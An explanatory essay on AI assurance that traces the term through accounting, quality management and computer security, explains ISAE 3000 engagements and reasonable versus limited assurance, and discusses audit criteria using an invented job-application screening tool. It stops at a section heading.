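# AI assurance: how accounting, cyber security and quality management shaped the checking of AI systems

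## What assurance means and where the word comes from

AI assurance is the work of measuring and evaluating an AI system and communicating the result, so that other people can decide how far to rely on it. They may be companies that want to buy the system, regulators, or members of the public whose loan requests or medical scans it processes. Accountants, software engineers, certification bodies, academic researchers and the developers' own staff all do this work. Most of their methods are older than the AI systems they now check. Accountants developed theirs by examining companies' accounts for investors. Computer security specialists learned to test whether a machine protects the information on it, and manufacturers and their customers developed ways to check that goods meet a specification.

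The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), a guide for newcomers, divides the work into three steps. Measuring means gathering data on how a system behaves, along with documents on its design and management. Evaluating means assessing the system's risks and effects, for instance by comparing the data with benchmarks in a published standard. Communicating means presenting the findings to whoever needs them, as a report, a dashboard or eventually a certificate.

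Suppose a supermarket chain is thinking of buying a software company's tool that reads job applications, scores them and passes the highest-scoring ones to a recruiter. Measuring would mean running the tool on several thousand past applications, recording the scores and collecting the company's documents on how it built the model. Evaluating would mean checking those records against criteria, such as whether the scores pick out the people the chain's recruiters would want to see, and whether older applicants get through less often than younger ones by more than a stated limit. The last step would be to report the results to the chain's head of recruitment, who is not a statistician and has to decide whether to sign the contract.

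In the evaluating step, the assessor (the person or firm that gathers the evidence and reaches the conclusion) needs a benchmark that others also accept. Without standards, the officials say, "we have advice, not assurance". An expert who calls the screening tool good may well be right, but the chain cannot compare her verdict with another expert's verdict on a rival tool, because the two may have meant different things by "good".

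### Trust and trustworthiness

The account of trust behind these steps comes from *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), published by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), which advised the UK government on data and AI. The roadmap distinguishes trust, which is whether somebody relies on a thing, from trustworthiness, which is whether the thing deserves it. Either can exist without the other. If the supermarket chain buys the tool because of a good demonstration, and the tool turns out to mark down everyone with a gap in their work history, the chain has misplaced its trust. The chain could also miss out on a sound tool by rejecting it over a newspaper story about a different product. Justified trust is trust in something that deserves it, based on evidence.

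It follows that assurance can succeed by lowering trust. An assessor who finds that the tool fails older applicants, and persuades the chain not to buy it, has done the job as well as one who clears it. Official writing tends to focus on cases where assurance builds confidence and so speeds adoption, but CDEI wanted users of assurance to be able to direct "their trust or distrust accordingly".

CDEI named two obstacles to justified trust. The first is an information problem, because somebody has to find out, reliably and consistently, whether the system is trustworthy, and buyers seldom have the skill or the access to do this. The second is a communication problem, because the people who hold the evidence must get it to the people who need it, at a level of detail the recipients can use. Solving one does not solve the other. The software company may have tested its tool carefully and written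 up the results in two hundred pages of statistics, but the chain's head of recruitment may still be unable to tell that document from a sales brochure. A badge on the company's website is easy to understand, but there may be no tests behind it.

### Audit, certification and other neighbouring terms

Evaluation is the middle step on its own. A research group that publishes the screening tool's error rates has evaluated the tool. That evaluation becomes part of assurance when somebody draws a conclusion from it for a person who will rely on that conclusion.

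An audit is a systematic check of records, processes or behaviour against stated criteria. The American Society for Quality's *Quality Glossary* adds that auditors work from a sample and are independent of what they audit. The UK government lists two kinds of audit that matter for AI. A bias audit looks for unfair bias in a system's input data and decisions. For the screening tool, an auditor would compare how often applicants from different groups reach the recruiter. A compliance audit checks whether an organisation follows regulations, the law and its own policies. If the chain's policy requires recruiters to read a sample of the rejected applications, a compliance auditor would check whether they do. Either audit can form part of an assurance exercise, which may also use performance tests, risk assessments or mathematical proof.

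Conformity assessment means showing that a product, service or system meets stated requirements, usually before it goes on sale. CDEI counted testing, inspection and certification as forms of conformity assessment. Certification is an independent body's written statement that a product, process, person or organisation meets a standard, and readers need to know which of those a certificate covers. In ICAEW's *What is AI assurance in practice?* (2025), a conference report from the chartered accountants' institute, Tim McGarr of the British Standards Institution (BSI) explained that BSI tests products and certifies organisations. It already certifies organisations against ISO 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI. If the maker of the screening tool held that certificate, the supermarket chain would know that the company has orderly routines for its AI work, but not whether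 this tool treats applicants fairly.

Accreditation is formal recognition that a testing or certifying body is itself competent and impartial. In Britain, the UK Accreditation Service checks bodies such as BSI. The word has had another meaning in computer security. The US Department of Defense (1985), in its criteria for secure computers, nicknamed the Orange Book, used "certification" for an assessment of a system's security in a specific operational setting and "accreditation" for the formal approval to use it there. An engineer with a defence background and a certification manager can therefore misunderstand each other when they use these terms.

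A separate set of terms describes who does the checking. When the software company tests its own tool, that is a first-party assessment. When the supermarket chain tries the tool on its own past applications before buying, that is a second-party assessment, because the customer is checking the supplier. A third-party assessment comes from an outsider independent of both. Any of these parties can in principle use any of the methods above, except certification, which by definition needs an independent body. Everyday usage is less precise. In *AI Assurance Taxonomies*, Houghton and King (2024) surveyed 1,347 business leaders and managers for the UK government. Half thought that "audit", "assessment" and "assurance" differed in meaning. Respondents tended to think that a company could do its own testing but that an audit was formal and done by an outsider, although many companies employ internal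 auditors.

### The word in three trades

Officials wrote in the 2024 guide that the term "assurance" was "originally derived from accountancy" and spread from there to fields such as cyber security and quality management. One way to check this is to compare the dates when the word was used in each of the three fields.

The oldest of them come from the telephone industry. *George D. Edwards*, the American Society for Quality's short biography of its first president, credits Edwards with coining "quality assurance". He headed the inspection engineering department at Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the Bell telephone system, and was Bell's director of quality assurance. In a 1946 magazine advertisement, reproduced in RF Cafe's *Bell Telephone Advertisement*, the Laboratories recalled that a Quality Assurance Department had been "a novelty back in the nineteen-twenties", but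 an advertisement written two decades later is weak evidence for a date. Shewhart (1958), *Nature and Origin of Standards of Quality*, is stronger evidence. Walter Shewhart, a pioneer of statistical quality control, wrote the paper in 1935, and the editors who later printed it identified it as an internal memorandum of the Quality Assurance Department. Unless they used a later name for the department, Bell was using the phrase by the mid-1930s.

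The practice of quality assurance is older than the term. In *Corporate Learning and Quality Control at the Bell System, 1877–1929*, Miranti (2011) begins his history of Bell's quality assurance in 1877, applying the modern term to decades when Bell was still working out how to organise and control such activities.

Military buyers then extended quality assurance beyond telephones. *New DoD Quality Assurance Practices* (Richter and Lorber, 1994) describes how, before the Second World War, US government inspectors examined every item a contractor delivered, and how the Army began checking samples instead in 1942. In the early 1950s the Air Force began requiring its major contractors to run their own quality programmes, because inspecting finished aircraft and missiles did not give enough evidence that they were sound. The Defense Department followed late in the decade with a common specification,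 MIL-Q-9858. Quality Digest dates it to 1959 and calls it the department's first set of quality system requirements, although the Air Force's came earlier. The magazine also reports that NASA wrote its own version three years later, a nuclear requirement followed in 1969, and NATO then produced a series of "Allied Quality Assurance Procedures". When the international standard ISO 9001 appeared in the late 1980s, its title described it as a model for quality assurance.

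In quality management, the word covers much of what a producer does to get things right. IISE's *Z94.16*, a vocabulary for industrial engineers, defines quality assurance as the planned and systematic actions that provide "adequate confidence" that a product will satisfy its requirements. ASQ points out that "assurance" can mean giving confidence, being certain, or making certain. A factory manager who tightens a process is making certain, while an auditor who reports on the factory to a customer is giving confidence. Much of the later confusion about AI assurance arises when people who mean one of these talk to people who mean the other.

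By the 1980s the word had a technical sense in computer security. The Department of Defense first published the Orange Book in August 1983 and reissued it as a departmental standard in December 1985. The book divided its requirements into security features and assurance. A feature is something the computer does, such as checking who a user is before opening a file. Assurance is the ground for believing that the feature is present and works as intended. The department therefore required mechanisms that outsiders could evaluate independently. A system could have every required feature and still offer little assurance if nobody could examine how it worked.

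The use of "assurance" in computer security grew out of a military problem. In the late 1960s, several people with different security clearances began to share one machine. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) traces the effort to keep secrets apart on such machines across defence advisory panels, Air Force projects and government-funded research. It does not present accountants as the source of the idea, but there is one possible link. In 1977 and 1978 the US National Bureau of Standards held workshops on the audit and evaluation of computer security. Sheila Brand, who directed the production of the Orange Book, believed that the 1977 workshop changed the thinking of Stephen Walker, the official who moved the Defense Department towards evaluating commercial products. Lipner reported her view but cautioned that the workshop's own report does not explicitly call for such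 evaluations. People concerned with audit may therefore have influenced the policy, but this does not show that security took the word from them.

Accountants had long sold one main form of assurance, the audit opinion, in which an independent accountant states whether a company's financial statements are fair. In 1994 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants set up a Special Committee on Assurance Services to find other assurance services to sell. The Journal of Accountancy also called it the Elliott committee, after its chairman, Robert Elliott, a partner at the accounting firm KPMG Peat Marwick. The motives were largely commercial. *Opportunities for Assurance Services in the 21st Century* (Lea, 1996), a progress report by a committee member, listed flat revenue from accounting and auditing between 1989 and 1994, increasingly contentious litigation, and the shrinking share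 of useful business information that an audit covered.

The committee defined assurance services as independent professional services that "improve the quality of information ...". Elliott and Pallais (1997) explained in *Are You Ready For New Assurance Services?* that this included the audit and attestation, where an accountant reports on a claim that somebody else has made. It excluded consulting, which gives advice or installs systems. The information could be financial or not, and could concern a past event or a process still running. The committee drew up business plans for six new services. One would have assessed the security of electronic commerce. In another, ElderCare-Plus, an accountant would report to adult children on whether carers were looking after their elderly parents as agreed, a market the committee put at $2 billion to $7 billion. Even on paper, the new services were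 not clearly separate from consulting. Lea conceded that many of them amounted to an extra component on existing consulting work, and the ElderCare accountant could supply some of the services directly as well as report on them.

### One line of descent or several

These dates contradict the official statement as a history of the word. Bell had a Quality Assurance Department nearly sixty years before the Elliott committee met, and the Defense Department made assurance a formal requirement for computers eleven years before it. Accountants did use the word before 1994, since the committee's original instructions, quoted by Lea, already referred to an "audit/assurance function". The committee then widened the term and built a market around it. But neither the Bell sources nor the Orange Book's account of its origins contains any sign of borrowing from accountants. "Assurance" is an ordinary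 English word for a promise or for confidence, and each trade most likely picked it up separately and gave it a local meaning.

In its 2021 roadmap, CDEI wrote that assurance "as a service" draws originally from the accounting profession. This is much easier to defend than the 2024 guide's claim about the term itself, because financial audit centres on an outside professional who reports to one party on the claims of another. Mark Cankett, a partner at Deloitte, told the ICAEW conference that finance had spent more than 200 years building the architecture around that role.

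The methods also come from more than one source. Bell's engineers learned to control quality because the company had to certify its own equipment, while the security evaluators were trying to keep classified files away from users without clearance. The trades share a division of roles, in which one party sets the standard and another checks against it. CDEI observed similar roles and institutions in fields from cyber security to product safety. The trades later moved into one another's fields, and the accountants' plan to assess electronic commerce is an early case.

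### How the idea reached AI

AI assurance borrowed deliberately from accounting. Emre Kazim, who co-founded the AI governance company Holistic AI, told the ICAEW conference that he and his colleagues at University College London had set out to audit algorithms as seriously as accountants audit finance. They worked through explainability, robustness, privacy and bias before settling on "assurance" as the umbrella term. Their work fed into the 2021 roadmap, in which CDEI took its model of an assurance exercise, with its five formal elements, directly from the accounting profession. The techniques CDEI included in that model came from many other sources.

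CDEI also wanted AI assurance to become an industry. It pointed to British cyber security, which employed 43,000 people in 2019 and contributed nearly £4 billion to the economy, and argued that AI assurance could grow in the same way. The Elliott committee had made a similar argument about electronic commerce and elder care. A commercial motive is a reason to look closely at who profits when demand for assurance grows, though it does not make the methods unsound. In the 2024 guide, the UK government kept CDEI's ideas, turned measuring, evaluating and communicating into three named steps, and tied them to the principles it had set for regulators in 2023, including safety, fairness and accountability. It also extended assurance to the most capable AI models, where it would include testing for harmful capabilities.

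Engineers were developing a separate account of assurance at the same time. In *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Assurance*, Batarseh, Freeman and Huang (2021) reviewed research published between 1985 and 2021. They traced the field's history from Alan Turing's 1950 test of machine intelligence through the testing of software, without mentioning accountants. Their remark that the term had rarely applied to conventional software engineering is hard to reconcile with the Orange Book, which had applied it to operating systems decades earlier. They define AI assurance as a process, running through every stage of development, that makes certain a system's outcomes are valid, explainable, unbiased and fair, among other things. If the screening tool favours younger applicants, assurance in this sense has failed until somebody corrects the tool. Under the UK government's definition, an assessor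 who measures the bias and tells the supermarket chain about it has provided assurance, whether or not the software company fixes the tool.

### The dispute over the name

British businesses tend to prefer other names to the government's term, "AI assurance". When Houghton and King asked what to call the processes that ensure AI works and that people use it as intended, 30% of respondents chose "AI governance", 20% chose "AI quality assurance", the older phrase from manufacturing, 13% chose "AI risk management" and 10% chose "AI assurance". Someone at a bank told the researchers that "AI assurance" was "too woolly" and left out risk. These results need careful interpretation because the terms mean different things. Governance covers every means of steering AI, including laws and company rules, and assurance is the part that checks whether people follow them. Since the question asked about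 processes that *ensure* good behaviour, respondents had reason to choose the broader term.

Some accountants avoid the word "assurance" because it is legally regulated in many places and a firm can misuse it. In the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, published in late 2025, Danielle Supkis Cheek of the accounting software company Caseware argued against "AI audit", which readers may take to mean a financial audit in which the auditor uses AI. She preferred "assurance over AI", but her company calls its own document an "evaluation report" for that legal reason. BSI typically speaks of "conformity assessment", and Lukasz Szpruch of the Alan Turing Institute told the ICAEW audience that AI assurance has no fixed definition at present. The supermarket chain might therefore receive much the same work on its screening tool as an audit, an evaluation report or a conformity assessment, depending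 on who did it and in which country. The head of recruitment will learn very little from the name. She needs to know who checked the tool, what they checked it against, and whether they had any stake in the result.

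## The parts of an assurance engagement

The five elements that CDEI borrowed from accounting come from the rules accountants follow when they report on something other than a company's past financial statements. The international version of those rules is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), written by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). It covers subjects including sustainability, compliance with a law and the operation of an IT system.

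An engagement is one job of assurance work on agreed terms. Like the Elliott committee, the board does not count consulting as assurance. It also excludes "agreed-upon procedures", in which the accountant and the client agree on the tests and the accountant reports the results without drawing a conclusion. If the supermarket chain asks an accountant to run 500 old applications through the screening tool and hand over the scores, the chain will have to decide for itself what the scores mean.

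The IAASB distinguishes the thing an assessor reports on from the information about it. A company's emissions are the "underlying subject matter", and its greenhouse gas statement is the "subject matter information". For the screening tool, the subject matter could be how it treats older applicants, and the information could be a table of pass rates that the software company publishes. The assessor looks for misstatements, which are differences between the published information and what applying the criteria correctly would have produced. A misstatement is material if it could reasonably influence the decisions of people who rely on the information.

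The table may accurately show that the tool passes older applicants half as often as younger ones. If the criteria cover only how to calculate the rates, the assessor will still find no misstatement. A buyer who sees only her clean conclusion may mistake it for approval of the tool.

### The five elements

Every engagement needs an assessor, a responsible party, and an intended user other than the responsible party. The client who commissions the work can be the responsible party but not the assessor. When the responsible party commissions the work, this creates conflicts of interest that accountants have separate rules to manage.

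It is often hard to say who is responsible for an AI system. The software company may have built its tool on another developer's language model, while the supermarket chain decides how high an applicant must score to reach a recruiter. If too few older applicants get through, the cause could lie with any of the three. *AI assessments*, a 2025 policy paper by the accountants' body ACCA and the accounting firm EY, warns that the number of organisations involved can make it difficult even to identify what to assess. The IAASB considers a written acknowledgement the best evidence of who is responsible. If nobody gives one and the chain simply hires an assessor to examine the tool from outside, the software company does not have to give her records or confirm that it has disclosed everything relevant, so she may be unable to reach a conclusion.

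Job applicants have the most to lose from a biased hiring tool, but they may not count as intended users of the assurance report. Where many people could read a report, the board lets the assessor limit the intended users to major stakeholders with significant interests in common. The assessor judges how serious an error is by whether it could change those users' decisions. A flaw that shuts out a small group of applicants might not change a retailer's decision to buy the tool, and so might not be judged serious.

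The subject matter must be something that people can identify and measure consistently. For an AI system, that means specifying the version, the settings, the place of use and the period. Otherwise, two assessors examining "the screening tool" in March and in June may be looking at different software, and may contradict each other without either being wrong. A narrow subject matter is also risky, because the company may have picked the part that looks best. The IAASB gives the example of a business that seeks assurance on environmental programmes with good results while more significant ones have done worse. The software company could do the same by offering only the tool's results for warehouse jobs.

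Criteria are suitable if they are relevant to the users' decisions, complete, neutral, understandable and reliable, meaning that different assessors would get reasonably consistent results from them in similar circumstances. Users must also have access to the criteria. The IAASB gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases within three months. "Fairness" has the same problem. ACCA and EY warn that such words are ambiguous unless somebody specifies them further, and that vague criteria may make assurance impossible. Offering a lower level of assurance does not solve this problem, because the IAASB holds that criteria unsuitable for one level are unsuitable for the other. The assessor can narrow the job to an aspect that has suitable criteria, such as the gap in pass rates between age groups, and make clear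 that her report covers only that aspect.

Choosing the criteria can involve negotiation. Danielle Supkis Cheek of Caseware told the Journal of Accountancy that the vendor first has to work out which risks it is trying to guard against, which later helps determine the criteria. She calls this stage "scope negotiation". The IAASB thinks an engagement is more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended users helped choose the criteria, so a buyer has reason to ask to take part.

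Evidence must be sufficient in quantity and appropriate, meaning relevant and reliable. More evidence may not make up for poor evidence. As a rule, the board treats evidence as more reliable when it comes from outside the organisation, when the assessor obtains it directly, and when it is documented. The usual procedures apply to AI with little change. An assessor can inspect the tool's design documents, recalculate its pass rates from the logs, rerun old applications to see whether the scores match, watch recruiters at work, ask a retailer to confirm which version it used, compare one month's results with another's, and question the engineers. She must also ask the company's managers for a signed statement that they have told her everything relevant. Neither this statement nor the engineers' answers can replace other evidence that ought to exist, because both give only the company's view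 of its own product.

The assessor must give her conclusion in a written report that identifies the level of assurance, the subject matter, the criteria and any significant limitations, explains who is responsible for what, and summarises her work. She may not report by symbol alone, so a badge on the software company's website is acceptable only if the written report is readily available with it, for instance through a link. Without the report, a buyer cannot tell what the assessor checked.

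Here is one possible engagement on the screening tool, with invented details:

| Element | The screening tool |
|---|---|
| Three parties | Responsible party: the software company. Assessor: an accounting firm. Intended users: the supermarket chain and other retailers thinking of buying the tool. |
| Subject matter | Which applicants version 4.2 of the tool passed on to recruiters at three retailers that already use it, from January to June 2026. |
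| Criteria | At each retailer, applicants aged 50 or over reach a recruiter at no less than 90% of the rate for younger applicants. The company publishes this limit and the method of calculation. |
| Evidence | Score logs and applicants' ages direct from the retailers, the assessor's own calculation of the rates, a rerun of a sample of applications, and the record of changes to the software. |
| Written conclusion | A signed and dated report, available to all prospective buyers. |

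### Testing a claim or measuring the tool

The software company could publish a statement that version 4.2 met the age criterion at all three retailers, which the assessor would then test. The IAASB calls this an attestation engagement. In a direct engagement, the company makes no such statement, and the assessor measures the pass rates herself and reports them with her conclusion. The IAASB wrote its detailed requirements for attestation engagements and allows assessors to adapt them for direct ones.

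In an attestation, the company decides what to claim and makes the claim on the record. It must have its own reasonable basis for the claim, so it has to measure properly itself rather than rely on the assessor's visit. A direct engagement makes more sense where the company has never measured what buyers care about, or where buyers do not trust it to choose the measure. This adds a source of error, because the assessor may measure badly and there is no earlier measurement to compare with hers. The company cannot turn a direct engagement into an attestation by signing a statement afterwards.

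German accountants already have a standard for AI, IDW PS 861, issued in March 2023. ACCA and EY explain that the auditor examines management's description of an AI system, including its comments on whether the system complies with the chosen criteria. Those criteria cover ethics, law, traceability, IT security and performance. The resulting reports follow ISAE 3000, according to *The EU AI Act in conjunction with IDW PS 861*, a guide by the audit firm Rödl & Partner.

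### Reasonable and limited assurance

An assessor always runs some risk of clearing information that is materially wrong. The IAASB calls this engagement risk and traces it to several sources. The information may be prone to error, the company's own checks may fail to catch the error, and the assessor's tests may miss it. In an attestation, the assessor directly controls only the last of these.

For reasonable assurance, the practitioner must reduce the overall risk to an acceptably low level. For limited assurance, she may accept a higher risk if the work still adds to users' confidence to a degree "clearly more than inconsequential". The board sets no percentages for either level, and limited assurance can fall anywhere between that minimum and just short of reasonable assurance. The criteria must be equally suitable at both levels, and the threshold for a material error is the same.

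Reasonable and limited assurance require different work. To give reasonable assurance on the screening tool, the assessor would study the company's controls over its logs and calculations and check that they exist. If she meant to rely on the controls, she would also test whether they worked throughout the six months. She would recalculate the pass rates for each month and rerun a sample of applications, using statistics to help choose the sample size. For limited assurance, she might ask the staff how they calculate the rates, compare quarterly totals, look for unusual changes and rerun few or no applications. If something looked wrong, such as a sudden fall in the pass rate for older applicants in April, she would have to investigate until she could confirm the problem or rule it out.

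A conclusion with reasonable assurance takes a positive form: "In our opinion, version 4.2 met the published age criterion, in all material respects, at the three retailers between January and June 2026."

With limited assurance, the assessor reports only that she found no sign of failure: "On the basis of the work described in this report, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that version 4.2 fell materially short of the published age criterion at the three retailers between January and June 2026."

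The second sentence is only as reliable as the work behind it, since an assessor who checks very little will find few problems. The IAASB therefore requires her to state that the level of assurance is substantially lower than in a reasonable assurance engagement, and expects her to describe her procedures in more detail. A single report can also give reasonable assurance on one claim, such as the tool's pass rates, and limited assurance on another, such as how well its scores predict performance at work, so a buyer needs to check which conclusion applies to each claim.

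Even reasonable assurance is less than certainty, because assessors test samples, rely on judgement, and mostly work with evidence that is persuasive but not conclusive. The board wants users to get more assurance where a wrong conclusion would harm them more, and accepts that limited assurance would sometimes be too weak to be meaningful.

### When the assessor cannot give a clean conclusion

When the assessor finds a material error or cannot get the evidence she needs, her conclusion depends on how much of the statement the problem affects. If the problem is material but confined to one part, she gives a qualified conclusion, which clears everything "except for" the matter she describes. For example, she might clear the software company's statement except for one retailer's March figures, because the company got them wrong or the retailer had deleted the logs.

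Some problems are pervasive, meaning they affect the information as a whole or a substantial part of it. If the tool failed the age criterion at all three retailers, the assessor would conclude that the company's statement is wrong, which is called an adverse conclusion. If none of the retailers would release its logs, she would disclaim a conclusion, meaning she would decline to give one. She can also withdraw from the job where the law allows.

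The tool may be sound even if the assessor issues a disclaimer. But a disclaimer leaves the supermarket chain without the assurance it wanted, so the software company has good reason to avoid one. The IAASB expressly forbids changing a reasonable-assurance engagement into a limited one because the evidence is insufficient. If the client's restrictions would clearly lead to a disclaimer, the assessor must normally refuse the engagement at the start. The board also notes that a refusal to provide information can count as evidence.

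### What a reader may infer

The same favourable conclusion supports different inferences depending on the subject matter. If the assessor concludes that the model inside the screening tool ranks a set of test applications accurately, the supermarket chain learns that the model can do the task under test conditions, but nothing about the passing score the chain will set or how its recruiters will use the ranking.

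A conclusion about the deployed system, like the one drafted above, covers those things, but only for the three retailers and the six months. The chain has to judge how closely its own applicants and settings resemble those of the three retailers. If most of its applicants are students looking for weekend work, the results from a retailer that mainly hires experienced managers may be a poor guide.

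The assessor could also report on a process, such as the software company's routine of testing every new version for age bias before release. This gives the chain some reason to expect that the company will test later versions too, but it does not show how any version scored. A conclusion about how the whole company manages its AI, as with the ISO 42001 certificate, is even less specific to the tool. ACCA and EY describe how an accountant could use ISAE 3000 to assess a company against that standard. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for the firms that issue the certificates. ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* warns that people sometimes wrongly assume ISO/IEC 42006 applies to all AI audits. Compact's *AI assurance strategies for black box models*, an article for auditors, adds that the standard does not cover assurance of individual AI systems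 and does not yet fit with ISAE 3000.

Laws also differ in what they require an assessor to examine. According to ACCA and EY, New York City's bias audits of hiring tools examine outcomes, including selection or scoring rates for each group. Conformity assessments under the EU's AI Act examine a provider's quality management system and technical documentation. A vendor could truthfully call its tool "independently assessed" after either one, if an outsider had done the work.

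Carrie Kostelec of the American accountants' institute told the Journal of Accountancy that she expects assessors to report on functionality mostly at the companies that develop AI, and on governance at those that use it. If she is right, the supermarket chain may get one report on how the tool performs and another on the chain's oversight of AI. Neither report has to cover how the tool and the oversight work together, although an applicant's chances depend on it.

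### A subject that keeps changing

One objection is that accountants' methods are meant for fixed records, while AI systems can change. A year's accounts describe past events, but the screening tool may behave differently next month because the company has released a new version or different people are applying. ACCA and EY say that model drift, a change in a model's results over time, can make an assessment outdated and misleading. They add that the variability of AI systems makes results harder to reproduce.

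Accountants have long given assurance on more than fixed records. In SOC 2 reports, for example, they report on whether a company's internal controls worked over a stated period, even though controls become less effective as conditions change and staff stop following procedures. They also give assurance on sustainability reports, whose figures are often not financial, and on forecasts. For a forecast, they conclude whether the company prepared it properly, but not whether it will come true. The IAASB handles change by tying the conclusion to a date or period. An assessor who reports on a process ordinarily gives no conclusion on whether it will keep working.

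The reply shows that accountants can give assurance on an AI system, but the precedents are less help to a buyer. An assessor of a sustainability report measures a different kind of thing, but still looks back over a finished year. The supermarket chain wants to know how the tool will treat next year's applicants, and the assessor's conclusion covers only the period up to June. A software company can replace the model inside its tool overnight, so last year's record is a less reliable guide to the tool than to a payroll department that keeps the same staff and routines.

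The assessor has little duty to follow such changes. She must consider relevant events up to the date of her report, and respond if she later learns of a fact that might have changed it, but she does not have to keep looking for such facts. If the company releases version 5 a week later, her conclusion about version 4.2 remains correct, but the chain is buying a version she did not assess. A careful buyer would ask for a second conclusion, on how the company tests and approves changes, and for a new report after any major change.

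### A trial of third-party assurance

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University try to turn the accountants' idea into a working method for AI. They set five requirements for the method. It should examine both how an organisation built a system and what the system does. It should cover every stage of the system's life and everyone involved, from executives to the people the system affects. It should also give assessors clear instructions, lead to concrete recommendations, and come with evidence that it is usable and effective. An earlier review by some of the same researchers found no such evidence for about two-thirds of the existing tools for responsible AI.

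Their assessor interviews people in each role and collects data, code, models and documents. She then grades each part of the work from "lagging" to "industry-leading", once for the process and once for the outcome. She also gives the whole system one of four overall grades. Three of these place the system below the industry's baseline, at the baseline, or in line with best practice. The fourth, much like a disclaimer, means that she had inadequate access.

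Kim and colleagues credit business accounting for their idea of assurance, but their version differs from the IAASB's. They say an audit checks outcomes, usually after the event, while assurance also examines processes and helps the organisation to improve. Their source for this distinction in accounting is an accounting firm's blog. The IAASB treats an audit of financial statements as a form of assurance, and an assessor may report on outcomes or on processes. She may also make recommendations if she keeps them clearly separate from her conclusion. If she advises the software company on repairing its tool and returns a year later to grade the result, she is partly grading her own advice, and the accountants' code of ethics lists such self-review as a threat to objectivity. The researchers also define a third party more loosely, as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys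 the system, which could include a colleague from another department.

The researchers tried the method on two real systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, which had already decommissioned it. Four employees said the project began because the business was eager to show it was doing something with AI, though there was little evidence that the idea was technically feasible. The developers had not adequately consulted the intended users, and a designer described "building something that no one was asking for". The other system, still in testing, helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. The researchers interviewed seven people about it, including three end-users, one of whom wanted to know the model's later effects but had no way to find out. Both projects had staff turnover, and people struggled to recall early decisions. The researchers concluded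 that when resources are short, assurance may be most valuable early on, while problems are cheaper to fix and the people who made the decisions are still there.

They also interviewed six experts from financial services, the car industry and a non-profit organisation. The experts judged the method from a ten-minute presentation, without having used it. Most found it comprehensive and expected professionals to use it easily. However, one called it too high-level, and another thought it less suited to general-purpose AI. Some feared that assessors would reach different judgements. One could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance, because internal teams usually know the business and the system better.

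Two cases can show that structured interviews uncover real problems, but not whether the method finds more than an experienced consultant would or how much it misses, because the researchers had no comparison group and did not follow up. The document-tagging trial was not an independent test either, since they had used those same interviews to help design the grading scheme. More seriously, they collected no data, model results or documents in either trial, so they tested how the method assesses process but not how it assesses outcomes. An assessor under ISAE 3000 who had only those interviews could not properly conclude that either system performed well.

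Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory and say that properly testing effectiveness would need a long-term randomised study. They report that participants saw a need for a standard third-party method. The researchers recruited the expert participants through professional contacts and referrals, and all of these experts worked or had worked in assurance, auditing or governance. PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance, helped sponsor the research.

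## The criteria a system is checked against

An assessor's conclusion means little to a reader who does not know the criteria behind it, which is why UK officials distinguished assurance from advice. The *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, a catalogue from the UK's technology ministry (DSIT), lists regulation, standards, ethical guidelines and an organisation's own values as possible criteria. A software company that checks its tool against its own values may therefore meet criteria that no customer would have chosen.

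The same worry can lead to different checks. Narayanan Vaidyanathan of ACCA gave the journalist Riches the example of a business in Brussels that fears a cyber attack. An assessor could check whether the business's AI system meets the security requirements of the EU's AI Act, or whether the business takes sensible precautions and has a plan for an attack. Passing one check does not mean the business would pass the other, so clients need to know which one the assessor carried out.

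For a bias audit, the UK government suggests standards that cover what "bias" and "fairness" mean in this setting, what the organisation does to support fairness, how to measure bias, and what result is acceptable. If the standards set out how to measure bias but not what result is acceptable, an auditor can report a figure but can't judge whether the system passes. New York City's law on hiring tools specifies how to measure bias but not what result is acceptable.

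### Accurate, fair, safe and ethically built

In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) point to the tests accountants use to judge whether criteria are suitable: relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and understandability. They add that a criterion must let an auditor form an unambiguous opinion from evidence the auditor can obtain. Few words in a sales brochure meet that condition as they stand. The table shows how much an assessor could check for four such words.

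| Claim about the tool | What she can measure | What she can check that the company did | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | How often its verdicts match a stated outcome | Retested every new version | Which outcome matters, and how many mistakes are too many |
| Fair | Pass rates and error rates for each group | Investigated every gap above a stated size | Which groups and which measure matter |
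| Safe | How often a set of test requests makes it reveal private details | Searched for hazards and recorded incidents | How much risk applicants should bear |
| Ethically built | The share of training data that came with consent | Consulted the people the tool affects | Whether these steps were the right ones |

Accuracy looks like the easiest criterion to define. The software company could define it as agreement with past recruiters' decisions, and two assessors with the same records would get the same figure. That makes the criterion reliable, but it may not be relevant, because the chain wants people who will do the job well and its past recruiters may have chosen badly. Performance after a year in the job would be more relevant, but the chain has no such records for the people it rejected, so it cannot count the good applicants the tool turned away.

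Fairness is harder because reasonable measures of it can conflict. Suppose a warehouse job requires a forklift licence, and 400 of 1,000 male applicants and 300 of 1,000 female applicants hold one. A tool that passes every licence holder and nobody else makes no mistakes, but it passes women at three-quarters of the rate for men. To equalise the rates, it would have to reject licensed men or pass unlicensed women. The chain could instead drop the requirement and train its recruits. Measuring the tool cannot settle whether the chain should do so, and a standards body that picked one measure of fairness would only be making that choice for the chain.

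Criteria for "safe" and "ethically built" depend more on required steps. An assessor can't test for a harm that nobody has thought of, but can check whether the company looked for harms and acted on what it found. Lam and colleagues' criteria for bias require the company to make somebody accountable for the risk, define that person's duties, give them influence over changes to the product, and produce evidence that they did the work. Two assessors could agree on whether the company met these requirements, but a company can take every step and still build a harmful tool. If the company also wrote the list of steps, it may have left out the awkward ones, and the criteria would then fail the test of neutrality.

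### From impact assessment to formal verification

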